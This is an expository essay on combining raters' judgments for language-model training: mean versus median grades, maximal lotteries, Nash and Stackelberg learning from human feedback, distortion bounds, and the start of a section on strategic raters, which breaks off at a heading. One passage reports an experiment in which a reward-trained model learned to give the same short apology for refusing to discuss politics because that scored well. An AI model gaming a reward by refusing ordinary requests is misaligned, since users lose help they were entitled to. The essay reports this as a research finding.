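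The median avoids cycles only if the developer applies it to absolute grades. If the developer instead takes the median of the raters' gaps for each pair, the cycle returns. For A against B, the gaps are 3, −10 and 5, so the median gap favors A by 3. The median gap also favors B over C by 6 and C over A by 4. With an odd number of raters and no ties, the median gap always favors the same option as the majority vote. The mean avoids this problem because average gaps from full grades always sum to zero around a cycle.

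### Disagreements between the rules, and with the majority

Changing one grade can make the two rules disagree. If Rater 2 gives B a 7 instead of a 10, all three raters' rankings and the majority cycle stay the same. B's median is still 7, but its mean falls to 4.67, below A's 5, so the mean rule now picks A while the median rule still picks B.

Either rule can pick a response that loses a majority vote. This is unavoidable in a cycle, since a majority prefers some other response to whichever one wins. But it can also happen with only two options. Between A and B, the mean favors B because Rater 2's strong preference outweighs the other two raters' milder preferences for A. The usual defense is that the outvoted rater has much more at stake.

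That defense doesn't always work for the median. Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, gives an example with grades out of 20:

| | 50 voters | 50 voters | 1 voter | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate X | 20 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 14.4 |
| Candidate Y | 11 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5.5 |

Y has the higher median grade, although 100 of the 101 voters prefer X by 9 points each and the remaining voter prefers Y by only one point. The median favors Y even though X has both more supporters and stronger support.

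### How grades escape Arrow's theorem

Balinski and Laraki set five requirements for a rule that grades candidates. It must treat all candidates alike and all voters alike. A candidate who gets the same grade from every voter must receive that grade. Raising a candidate's grades must never lower the result, and the result must depend only on that candidate's grades. They prove that the rules meeting all five requirements are exactly those that apply one function, such as the mean or the median, to each candidate's grades separately. These requirements resemble the conditions that Arrow proved no rule based on rankings can meet together. Whether grades offer more than rankings depends on three assumptions about the raters.

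**Raters must share a scale**, meaning that they draw the lines between grades in the same places. Morreau's *Grading in Groups* describes two teachers who each mark one of two tests. Mr. Easy gives a B for scores as low as 60 percent, while Ms. Measly requires 85 percent for a B and gives a D for scores up to 65 percent. Jack gets a B from each, and Jill gets a B from Easy and a D from Measly. Jack has the better grades, but Jill could still have the higher total score, for example if Jack scored 63 and 88 and Jill scored 89 and 64.

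Morreau considers the case where nobody knows where the graders draw their lines, and where the graders' underlying collective opinion about two items depends only on what they think of those two. He proves that no rule that meets versions of Arrow's conditions can then guarantee a ranking that matches this opinion. The submitted grades still produce an orderly result, so readers can't detect the problem from the result alone.

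The reply is that people can learn a common scale. Expert panels do this with written definitions, worked examples and sessions in which members compare their grades. Morreau thinks such training can work for panels but doubts that anyone could train a whole electorate. Paid raters are closer to a panel than to an electorate. Morreau also suggests that in a large group, the effects of harsh and lenient grading might cancel out.

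Differences in raters' harshness are less likely to cancel out when only a few raters grade each response. *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates* (Laraki and Varloot, 2023) describes a French online primary in which each voter graded five of twelve candidates, chosen at random. Every candidate received more than 4,300 grades, so none was likely to face an unusually harsh set of voters, but a response with only three grades could easily face an unusually harsh set of raters. Laraki and Varloot propose predicting the missing grades and then taking the grade at the median or another fixed position in the full sorted list, so the result is only as accurate as the predictions.

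**Both rules assume that grades don't depend on which other responses the rater sees.** Each of the three raters gives one response a 10 and another a 0, as people might if they stretch the scale to fit the responses they see. Suppose they do the same when shown only A and B, so that Raters 1 and 3 give A a 10 and B a 0, and Rater 2 does the reverse. A then wins with a mean of 6.67 against 3.33. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, so the cycle returns. Both rules still satisfy Arrow's independence condition for any given set of grades, but showing a different set of responses changes the grades. A developer who rescales each rater's grades to run from 0 to 10 within every prompt creates the same problem.

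Balinski and Laraki reply that raters should judge merit rather than report their satisfaction. A wine judge may dislike a wine and still grade it highly. Morreau recounts their example from the 2002 French presidential election. Left-wing voters would have hated to see Jacques Chirac beat the Socialist Lionel Jospin, and were delighted to see him beat the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen, but they would probably have graded Chirac "Acceptable" or "Poor" against either opponent. A developer can encourage raters to grade this way by showing responses one at a time, next to a written description of each grade, though raters may then miss small differences that a direct comparison would reveal.

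**Equal grades count equally.** Two raters may agree on what a 2 looks like even if a bad answer matters far more to one of them. Comparing how much it matters to each requires the comparability between people that Sen found necessary. Morreau doesn't know whether utilities can be made comparable, but points out that committees routinely train their members to use words in the same way. That is a good reply if the grades measure merit, but it doesn't help a developer who wants them to measure how much each rater cares, because this training doesn't make the raters' stakes comparable.

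The median depends less on the spacing of grades than the mean does. Balinski and Laraki prove that, among continuous rules, only those that pick a fixed position in the sorted list of grades always give the same result when all raters' grades are stretched in the same way. Response D, with three 5s, overtook B on the mean when utility was the square root of the grade, but B's median stays ahead of D's under any such change. The result under either rule can change if a single rater uses the scale differently. Halving Rater 2's grades puts A ahead on the mean, as shown earlier. It also ties A and B at a median of 5, and the tie-break then chooses A.

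### Harsanyi's argument for the mean

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. It concerns lotteries, which suits this problem because a policy is a lottery over responses. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the group does too. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must also be indifferent. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities $u_i$, plus a constant:

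$$W(y) = c + \sum_i w_i\,u_i(y)$$

Under the indifference condition, the group's utility for a lottery can depend only on the individuals' expected utilities. Choosing between two lotteries by a coin toss averages both the individuals' expected utilities and the group's utilities for them. A function that always preserves such averages must be linear, apart from a constant.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They are all positive if the group must also prefer any lottery that some people prefer and nobody opposes. Equal weights, which give the mean, require the further assumption that the utilities are comparable and everyone counts equally.

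The median can conflict with this argument. Suppose three responses each get a 10 from two raters and a 0 from the third, with a different rater giving the 0 each time, while a fourth response gets a 7 from everyone. If grades are utilities, each rater expects 6.67 from a random draw among the first three, and would rather have the fourth. But the first three have medians of 10, and the fourth has a median of 7. Starting from a model that gives all four equally often, training on medians with $\beta = 1$ cuts the fourth response's share from 25 to 1.6 percent and lowers every rater's expected grade from 6.75 to 6.67. Training on means raises the fourth response's share to 32 percent and slightly raises every rater's expected grade.

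The weakest step in applying the theorem is treating grades as utilities in Harsanyi's sense. Rater 1's grades of 10, 7 and 0 would have to mean that the rater considers B exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 percent chance of A and a 30 percent chance of C. Developers don't normally ask raters about such gambles. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the theorem's assumption that the group's preferences follow expected utility. If only one of two people can receive a benefit, tossing a coin seems fairer than choosing one of them, but the two procedures can have the same sum of expected utilities.

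Another argument for adding grades, which doesn't use lotteries, requires that people who are indifferent between two options have no effect on which one wins. The mean meets this requirement because indifferent people add the same amount to both totals. Laslier shows how the median fails it with an example of eleven friends choosing between restaurants X and Y. Nine arrive on time, and X wins with a median of "Quite good" against "Acceptable". The last two rate X "Excellent" and Y "Very good". Their grades raise Y's median to "Good" and leave X's unchanged, so Y wins even though both of them prefer X. Y would also have won if they had been indifferent and rated both restaurants "Excellent", but X would have stayed ahead if they had rated both "Acceptable".

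According to Laslier, theorems based on this requirement lead either to adding up some numerical version of the grades or, at the extreme, to judging each option by the person it leaves worst off. The theorems don't establish that the raw grades are the numbers to add, because adding their square roots would also meet the requirement.

### The case for the median and its critics

Balinski and Laraki take their main argument for the median from the statistician Francis Galton, who wrote about group estimates in 1907. A majority would call any number above the median too high and any number below it too low. Using the median also avoids what Galton described as giving power to "cranks" in proportion to their crankiness, because a grade of 0 lowers the median no further than any other grade below it. Exaggeration therefore often doesn't change a response's grade, though raters may still have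 reasons to misreport.

Balinski and Laraki also prove that the median maximizes welfare, but they define welfare differently from Harsanyi. They assume that a judge's discontent grows with the distance between the final grade and the grade the judge thinks is right, and they measure that distance the same way for every judge. The median then minimizes total discontent. This is a good reason to use the median when raters are estimating a quality of the response, such as its accuracy. The reason is weaker when grades describe how much a response helps or harms each rater, because a rater harmed by a response also cares about the harm itself, not only whether the final grade is correct.

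Laslier's general criticism is that the median rule selects the option whose happiest half of voters has the highest minimum grade, regardless of how badly the other half does. In Laslier's example, voters are spread evenly along a political line from 0 to 1 and prefer positions closer to their own. After tie-breaking, majority judgment picks the center. If 51 percent of voters are on the right instead of 50, the winning position jumps to about 0.75, the middle of the right half. The position that beats every other in a majority vote moves only to 0.51.

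The jump matters less if the median is used as a reward. Half the voters are within about 0.245 of the new winner, and half are within about 0.25 of the center, so the two rewards are nearly equal. Training with a penalty for drift would barely favor the new winner over the center, unless the penalty were very small.

Another criticism of medians is that voters can get a better result by not voting. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (Kemm, 2023) gives an example in which 21 students choose between a high ropes course and the zoo. All but one prefer the ropes course, but the zoo has the higher median grade. If one of the students most enthusiastic about the ropes course had stayed home, the ropes course would have won.

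Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, answer both the majority objection and this one. They regard departing from majority votes as an advantage, because majority rule can go wrong even between two candidates. They also consider the no-show problem practically impossible, and prove that it can't occur with only three grades. Their claim about practice is plausible for elections with thousands of voters, but much less reassuring for a panel of three or five raters, where one person's absence can easily change the middle grade.

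### What each rule rewards

The choice between mean and median matters most when a response badly affects a few people. Suppose all ten raters give Y a 7. Eight of them give X an 8, but the other two find X insulting and give it a 0. X's mean is 6.4 and Y's is 7, so training on means favors Y. X's median is 8, so training on medians favors X, and it would still favor X if four of the ten raters found X insulting and gave it a 0.

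The same grades could come from two raters who misread the question. Their mistake would then lower X's mean but not its median, so the median would be the better choice. No formula can distinguish these cases using only the grades. A developer who expects mostly careless errors has reason to prefer the median, while one who worries about harm to minorities has reason to prefer the mean, or to check low grades before discarding their influence.

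The median also isn't always more stable than the mean. B's grades are 7, 10 and 0, with the 7 from Rater 1. If Rater 1's grade varied from 0 to 10 and the other two stayed fixed, B's median would also vary from 0 to 10, while its mean would vary only from 3.33 to 6.67. The median resists outliers when most grades lie close together, but when raters split into two groups, a few raters in between can determine it.

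Laslier borrows an example of this from Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for range voting. It imagines the American presidential election of 2000 with grades out of 20:

| | 49% of voters | 3% of voters | 48% of voters | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 20 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10.9 |
| Nader | 6 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Bush | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 9.6 |

Nader has the highest median grade even though only 3 percent of voters support him, because Gore's voters gave Nader a 6 and Nader's voters gave Gore a 4. A reward model trained on these medians would score the least popular option highest.

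Coarse scales also make ties between medians common. With three raters and five grades, the median can take only five values, while the mean can take thirteen. Raters may not use the whole scale either. When Balinski and Laraki tested majority judgment at a French wine competition in 2006, 97 percent of the grades fell on three of the five levels. Reducing the scale to three grades, which prevents the no-show problem, would make ties even more common.

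When two responses have equal rewards, training leaves their relative frequency as it was in the starting model. Majority judgment's tie-break can order them, but training needs numerical rewards. Balinski and Laraki suggest writing the successive majority grades as decimals, so that grades of 6, 7 and 8 become 7.0608 and grades of 3, 7 and 10 become 7.0310. The gap of 0.03 would have almost no effect at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it would multiply the better response's frequency relative to the other by about 1.35. The size of this effect comes from the decimal notation, not from anything the raters reported.

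The mean and majority judgment both leave some ties unbroken. *A new approach to grant review assessments* gives an example in which sixteen judges rate eight proposals on a five-point scale. Three of the proposals each receive eight 0s and eight 1s, so neither rule can separate them. Its remedy is to have the judges also rank their top three proposals, which records preferences between proposals they rated equally.

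## Targets that are lotteries over responses

A policy is a probability distribution over responses, so a developer can use a distribution as the training target instead of a score for each response. When majorities cycle, every response in the cycle loses a majority vote to another one, but a well-chosen lottery over the responses doesn't lose to any of them on average.

### The maximal lottery

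Imagine a game in which two players each submit a lottery over the responses to one prompt. They draw a response from each lottery, and the second player pays the first the margin of the first player's response over the second's. A negative margin means that the first player pays. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, this is a zero-sum game. A maximal lottery is a lottery $p$ that never loses on average, whatever lottery $q$ the other player submits:

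$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,m(y,z) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every } q$$

The game treats both players alike, so neither can guarantee more than zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some lottery always guarantees zero. If both players use such a lottery, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Peter Fishburn developed the idea as a voting rule in 1984. Linear programming can find such a lottery quickly.

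If one response beats all the others, the maximal lottery always picks it. For a cycle, suppose A beats B by $a$, B beats C by $b$ and C beats A by $c$, all positive. The margin against any lottery is an average of the margins against single responses, so it is enough that $p$ doesn't lose to A, B or C:

$$c\,p_C \ge a\,p_B, \qquad a\,p_A \ge b\,p_C, \qquad b\,p_B \ge c\,p_A$$

If any of the three probabilities were zero, these conditions would force the others to zero as well, so all three are positive. Multiplying the left sides together then gives the same product as multiplying the right sides, so none of the inequalities can be strict. Solving the three equalities gives

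$$p_A = \frac{b}{a+b+c}, \qquad p_B = \frac{c}{a+b+c}, \qquad p_C = \frac{a}{a+b+c}$$

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose 40 percent of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another 35 percent rank them B, C, A, and 25 percent rank them C, A, B. The margins are 0.3 for A over B, 0.5 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A, so the lottery picks A 50 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 30 percent. C comes up more often than B although fewer raters put it first, so the lottery doesn't give each group of raters its proportional share.

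Liu, Long and colleagues prove that the lottery mixes responses exactly when no response beats all the others, and that if there are no ties, the mix includes at least three. Two are never enough, because one would beat the other, and always choosing the stronger one would then beat the lottery. The researchers regard this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it helps a minority only when there is a cycle. If three raters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, the lottery always picks A, although two of the five raters rank it last.

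### Votes or grades as payoffs

The definition works with any kind of margin, and the choice of margin determines what happens to the three raters' cycle. The table shows the lottery for each of four kinds of margin and the average grade the three raters would give its responses.

| Margins used as payoffs | A over B | B over C | C over A | Maximal lottery | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
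| Votes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | One third each | 5.11 |
| Median difference in grades | 3 | 6 | 4 | A 46%, B 31%, C 23% | 5.13 |
| "Slightly" or "much" | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | Any mixture of A and B | 5.33 if mixed evenly |
| Average difference in grades | −2/3 | 1 | −1/3 | B always | 5.67 |

With votes, the lottery treats the cycle as a three-way tie. With average differences in grades, there is no cycle left, as always when every rater grades every response. The margin between two lotteries is then the difference between the average grades they achieve. The best lottery puts all its probability on the response with the highest average, which is the winner under range voting. (If two responses tie for the highest average, it may mix them.)

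The two-level labels fall in between, since they are enough to rule out C but not to choose between A and B. Full grades can still produce a lottery if different raters judge different pairs. In the earlier case, where each rater graded only one pair and the margins were 3, 6 and 5, the lottery would pick A 43 percent of the time, B 36 percent and C 21 percent.

The developer's choice of payoffs therefore determines how much the strength of preferences counts, and the maximal lottery only handles any cycle that remains.

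### Nash learning from human feedback

A linear program needs a list of responses, but a language model can produce too many to list. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to train a policy toward the equilibrium without listing the responses.

The first step is to replace the reward model with a preference model, a function $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that takes a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$. A developer can start with a language model prompted to choose between two responses, then fit it to human choices. The preference model's probabilities don't have to fit a single scale, so it can represent cycles.

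The preference model defines a game between two policies. The first policy's payoff is $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the average probability that people prefer its response to the other policy's. This payoff equals one half plus half the average vote margin, so for a fixed list of responses the equilibrium is the maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves this equivalence and extends it to indifferent raters, as long as they choose at random.

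As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy near the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Each player pays for its own drift, so the payoff becomes

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Munos and colleagues show that this game has exactly one equilibrium. For each prompt, the equilibrium policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta}$$

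This is the RLHF formula, except that the reward is the response's probability of winning against the policy itself. When a response becomes too common, the reward rises for any response that beats it.

The difference is large in the earlier example, where the starting model produced B half the time and A and C a quarter each. With $\beta = 0.1$, RLHF using a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on those responses led to a policy that gave A 71 percent of the time and C 2 percent. Nash learning with the same $\beta$ gives A 35 percent of the time, B 42 percent and C 23 percent. The two penalties aren't quite comparable, because rewards are on a log-odds scale, which changes about four times as fast as probability near an even split. Dividing $\beta$ by four to adjust for this, to 0.025, gives Nash shares of 36, 34 and 30 percent. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the Nash shares approach one third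 each, while the RLHF policy would approach A alone.

A preference model doesn't depend on how often each response appears in the data, as long as there is enough data on every pair. Munos and colleagues also show that the equilibrium lottery changes more smoothly with the population than a policy trained on a reward model does. In their example, one group prefers Y to X, another X to Z, and a third Z to Y, and each group is indifferent on the other two pairs. If their shares are 32, 34 and 34 percent, the lottery gives X and Y 34 percent each and Z 32 percent. A reward model scores X slightly highest, so a policy trained on it without a regularization penalty would always choose X. If the first group grew to 35 percent and the others shrank equally, that policy would switch entirely to Y, while no share in the lottery would change by more than three percentage points.

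### Why self-play needs a brake

Repeatedly training the policy to beat its latest version doesn't find the equilibrium for the three raters' votes, because the policy keeps cycling. The best reply to a policy that mostly gives A is to give only C, the best reply to that is to give only B, and the best reply to that is to give only A.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, makes each step smaller and pulls the opponent toward the starting model. At step $t$ it forms a mixture $\tilde\pi_t$ by multiplying powers of the two policies and then moves from that mixture toward the responses that beat it:

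$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\lambda\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\lambda\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\lambda P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the step size. The latest policy in Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium. With many older methods, only the average of all past policies does, so a developer would have to store them all.

For a large language model, the algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the mixture, then uses the preference model's comparison of the two as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the choice of mixture as a trade-off. At one extreme the policy plays against itself, and at the other it plays only against a fixed policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the approach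 to diffusion models, instead penalizes each new policy for moving far from the previous one.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether a language model trained this way reaches the lottery. They asked the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to choose a favorite color from red, green and blue. For each experiment, they generated 2,048 comparisons from an imaginary population. They trained one copy of the model with a reward model and standard reinforcement learning, and another with a self-play method related to Nash learning.

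In one population, three of five people ranked the colors blue, red, green and the other two ranked them red, green, blue. The reward-trained model almost always chose red, the Borda winner, while the self-play model almost always chose blue, which a majority prefers to each of the other colors. With green removed, the reward-trained model switched to blue and the self-play model didn't change. In a third population, with a cycle like the three raters', the self-play model chose each color about a third of the time. The reward-trained model always chose green, although the population's preferences gave it no advantage.

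These results match the theory closely, but the test was easy. It had one prompt and three one-word answers, and the preferences were known exactly. Training on long responses depends on a preference model's predictions for pairs that were not in its training data.

### How much welfare votes can lose

A lottery that no other lottery beats in votes may still serve raters badly, because votes don't show how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad this can get. Let $W(\pi)$ be the raters' average true utility for what a policy produces. The distortion of a rule is the worst case, over all populations, of

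$$\frac{\max_{\pi} W(\pi)}{W(\pi_{\text{rule}})}$$

when the rule has unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means the rule always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 5 means it may achieve only a fifth of the possible welfare.

The analysis assumes that every utility lies between 0 and 1, and that a rater who values $y$ at $u$ and $z$ at $v$ picks $y$ over $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u-v))$. A larger $\eta$ makes raters more likely to pick the response they value more. A rater who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 73 percent of the time if $\eta = 1$, and almost always if $\eta = 10$.

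The bound for the maximal lottery has a short proof. Let $k = \sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12$. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, and on each side it bends away from the straight line between its center and its end. It follows that

$$\sigma(\eta(u-v)) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\eta}{4}\,u - k\,v$$

Now compare the lottery $p$ with the response $y^*$ that has the highest welfare. The lottery wins at least half the votes against any response, so the left side, averaged over raters and over the lottery's draws, is at least zero. The right side is then at least zero too, which gives $\tfrac{\eta}{4}W(p) \ge k\,W(y^*)$, or

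$$\frac{W(y^*)}{W(p)} \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{4k} \;=\; \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

For large $\eta$ this is about $\eta/2$. It is 1.08 for $\eta = 1$ and 5.0 for $\eta = 10$.

No rule can guarantee better than this when there are many responses and each rater makes only one comparison. To see why, let $\eta = 10$ and suppose 4.8 percent of raters value response S at 1 and everything else at 0, while the remaining raters value S at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group almost always votes for S, and the second, much larger group votes against it only slightly more often than not. These effects cancel, so every pair splits evenly. S has an average utility of 0.048 and the other responses 0.0095, but no rule can identify S from the votes alone. If grades measured utilities, the average grades would identify it.

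The table lists the bounds. The bounds in the last column apply when the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model, and they compare that policy with the best one within the same limit.

| Training method | No limit on drift | With a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery or Nash learning | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | between about $\eta$ and order $\eta^2$ | at least exponential in $\eta$ |

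The Bradley-Terry upper bound is larger because the winner only has to do well against the average response in the pool. The proof compares the winner with that average and then the average with the best response, and each comparison contributes a factor of about $\eta/2$ to the bound.

Training on a reward model can do much worse when the policy's drift from the starting model is limited. In an example with $\eta = 10$ and three responses, nearly all raters value P at 0.1, Q at 0 and R at 1, but one in a thousand values Q at 1 and the others at 0. Suppose R appears 1,200 times as often as P or Q in the comparisons. P and Q then almost always face R and almost always lose, but Q wins slightly more often because of its few supporters. The reward model therefore scores Q above P, although 73 percent of raters would choose P over Q. If the starting model almost never produces R, the limit prevents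 the policy from moving to R, and training moves it from P to Q instead. Average utility falls to about a hundredth of what P would provide. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares P and Q directly.

This example needs a large mismatch between the responses that raters compared and those the starting model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be when the two match, as they roughly do when a developer collects comparisons on the model's own outputs. Their results also assume that utilities are comparable between raters, that all raters share the same $\eta$, and that the policy can produce any distribution over responses for each prompt. The bounds are all worst-case, so they don't show that Nash learning gives higher welfare on typical data.

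The guarantee also weakens as raters become more consistent, since $\eta/2$ grows without limit. The theorem gives no guarantee for raters who never choose at random, like the three in the running example. But the loss in that example happens to be small, with an average grade of 5.67 for the best response and 5.11 for the vote lottery, a ratio of 1.11.

### A policy that commits and a policy that refines

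Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, let the players move in turn. A Leader gives a response $y$. A Follower then sees it and gives another response $y'$, trying to produce one that people prefer. The Leader knows this will happen, so it looks for a response that holds up well even against the best reply. Without a KL penalty, an optimal Leader can always give the response $y$ that solves

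$$\max_{y}\,\min_{y'}\; P(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

The minimizing $y'$ is the Follower's best reply. Because the Follower sees the actual response, the Leader gains nothing by randomizing.

In a three-way cycle, the Leader picks the response that loses by the smallest margin. With the groups of 40, 35 and 25 percent, A loses to C by 20 points, B loses to A by 30 and C loses to B by 50, so the Leader picks A. The Follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A. In the three raters' cycle, every response loses by the same margin, so all three are equally good choices for the Leader.

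The Follower is useful when a user can ask for another answer. Suppose the policy is an even lottery over the three responses, one of which is the user's favorite. Two independent draws include the favorite 56 percent of the time, and three include it 70 percent of the time. If the Follower instead produces each later answer from the one before, two answers include the favorite 67 percent of the time, and three always include it because they cover the whole cycle.

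To test on real text, Pásztor and colleagues used HelpSteer2, whose human raters graded responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained a separate reward model for each quality, treating lower complexity and verbosity as better, and counted each model's preference between two responses as a vote. When they compared 20 responses to each prompt, the votes contained a cycle on 57 percent of prompts. This doesn't mean that most trios of responses cycle, because 20 responses form 1,140 trios and one cycle is enough for a prompt to count. The cycles also depend on counting votes, since averaging the five scores would have removed them all.

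The researchers then trained a model with half a billion parameters in three ways and scored the results with the same five-way vote. The table shows each version's win rate, in percent.

| | Against the untrained model | Against Nash-MD |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained | 59.3 | 39.3 |
| Nash-MD | 72.1 | – |
| Leader | 73.4 | 50.3 |
| Follower, improving the Leader's answer | 80.0 | 59.4 |

The Follower gets a second attempt, but this doesn't explain all of its lead. When the researchers asked the Nash-MD model to improve its own answers, simulated human votes favored the new version 49.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.6 percent for the Follower. Most of the benefit disappeared with larger models. At 3 billion parameters, the Leader won 36.2 percent of comparisons with Nash-MD and the Follower won 49.3 percent. The researchers think longer training might have helped the Leader.

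### When the preferences themselves are uncertain

Nash learning treats the preference model as correct, but a small error in the model can greatly change the lottery. Suppose the model estimates that X beats Y by 53 percent to 47, Y beats Z by 80 to 20 and Z beats X by 80 to 20. The lottery then gives X and Y about 48 percent each and Z about 5 percent. If Y actually beats X by 53 to 47, there is no cycle, and the correct lottery always picks Y. The mistaken lottery would still win 47 percent of votes against Y, but the developer would have trained toward a very different policy.

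In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) train the policy to do as well as possible against the worst combination of opposing policy and preference model, where the preference model must lie within a fixed distance $\rho$ of the estimate. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they solve a simpler version that gives a lower bound on the result.

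In 60 artificial cycles with one narrow margin and two wide ones, robust training with $\rho = 0.2$ raised the worst-case payoff in every case, by an average of 0.031 on a scale where 0.5 is a tie. But an overly cautious policy, trained for $\rho = 0.4$, did worse on average than ordinary Nash learning when the errors were no larger than $\rho = 0.1$.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarize online posts, and asked three language models that had played no part in the training to compare its summaries with those from Nash-MD. Across six tests (three judges at two levels of caution), the judges preferred the robust model's summaries on 49 to 73 percent of 1,000 posts, and on more than half in five of the tests. This is evidence that robust training helps when the final audience differs from the preference model. The tests provide little evidence about cycles,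 because only 1.4 percent of trios cycled under that preference model.

### Random answers, near-duplicates and lost intensity

The most common complaint about lotteries is that two users who ask the same question may get different answers for no reason they can discover. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. Maura-Rivero and colleagues see it as an advantage, because an even mixture reflects a lack of agreement and any fixed choice would be arbitrary. Language models also normally choose their words partly at random, so their responses already vary without a lottery.

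How much this inconsistency matters depends on the prompt. Few people would mind if a request for a poem produced three different styles. Three conflicting recommendations about medication would be worse, but there the developer should probably find out which answer is correct instead of relying on a vote. Where consistency matters and the question is one of preference, the Leader's rule of accepting the narrowest defeat is a reasonable alternative to a lottery, though it still needs an arbitrary tie-break for a symmetric cycle.

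Maximal lotteries avoid the distortion that exact copies cause in a Bradley-Terry fit, because a copy of B would only share B's probability. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change the lottery, however small its difference from the original. Suppose A beats B by 50.1 to 49.9 percent, so the lottery always picks A. If we add B′, a rewording of B that beats A and loses to B by that same margin, the three responses form a symmetric cycle and A's probability falls from 100 to 33 percent.

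Such jumps happen when votes are almost tied, and a KL penalty smooths them out. With $\beta = 0.01$ and a starting model that gives A half the time, A's share in this example would be 52.5 percent before the rewording appeared. It would be 50 percent afterward if the starting model split the other half evenly between B and B′. However, the penalty also makes the result depend more on the starting model.

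The most serious objection to using votes as payoffs is that votes lose most of the information about how strong preferences are. Defenders can reply that no rule using one anonymous comparison per rater has a better worst-case guarantee. But a developer who has grades isn't bound by that limit and can use the grades as payoffs instead.

Pásztor and colleagues' experiment shows how averaging grades can fail. The reward-trained model maximized the average of five scores, of which complexity and verbosity had the highest values. It ended up giving the same short apology for being unable to discuss politics, which beat the untrained model's answers on complexity 89 percent of the time but on helpfulness only 32 percent. The five-way vote gave each quality equal weight regardless of its scale, and the models trained on it improved on all five. The five reward models had no common scale, so their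 average was a poor measure of welfare. Human raters who use the scale differently create the same problem, and a rater who expects the developer to average the grades may also exaggerate. Votes are the safer payoff when the developer can't compare one rater's numbers with another's, while average grades are better when the numbers are comparable and the raters are honest.

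## What strategic raters can gain, and why it cannot be ruled out

Average grades identify the response with the highest total value only if raters report what they think. A rater who knows how the developer will combine the grades may get a result they prefer by misreporting their views.

### What counts as strategic misreporting

Suppose a rater thinks a response deserves a 5 but gives it a 10. This is strategic misreporting if the rater does it to get a policy whose responses they like better. It could instead be an error, such as misreading the response; carelessness, such as clicking through the form to finish sooner; or sabotage, meant to damage the model.

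Different kinds of inaccurate rating need different remedies. Averaging over many raters reduces random errors, and attention checks can catch careless raters, but strategic raters read closely and answer deliberately. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) explains that research on sabotage typically assumes an attacker corrupts some fraction of the data. Strategic raters misreport only when doing so benefits them, so a developer might look for a rule under which misreporting never benefits a rater.

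Such a rule is called strategyproof. Let $u_i(y)$ be rater $i$'s true utility for response $y$, and let $U_i(\pi)$ be the average of this utility over the responses that policy $\pi$ produces. A rule $f$ turns all the raters' reports into a policy. It is strategyproof if, for every rater $i$, every misreport $g_i$ and every combination $g_{-i}$ of the other raters' reports,

$$U_i\big(f(u_i,\,g_{-i})\big) \;\ge\; U_i\big(f(g_i,\,g_{-i})\big)$$

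A rule is approximately strategyproof, or $\varepsilon$-strategyproof, if misreporting never gains a rater more than $\varepsilon$. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes how researchers estimate this gain for auction rules learned by neural networks by searching for the misreport that benefits a bidder most. The search can miss the best misreport, and the estimate is then too low.

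The definition assumes that a rater wants only the highest expected utility from the final policy. It doesn't assume that the rater knows what the others will report. Honesty must be best whatever they report, so a rule fails if one rater could gain by misreporting in even one situation. It fails whether or not a real rater would recognize that situation.

### How Rater 3 changes the winner

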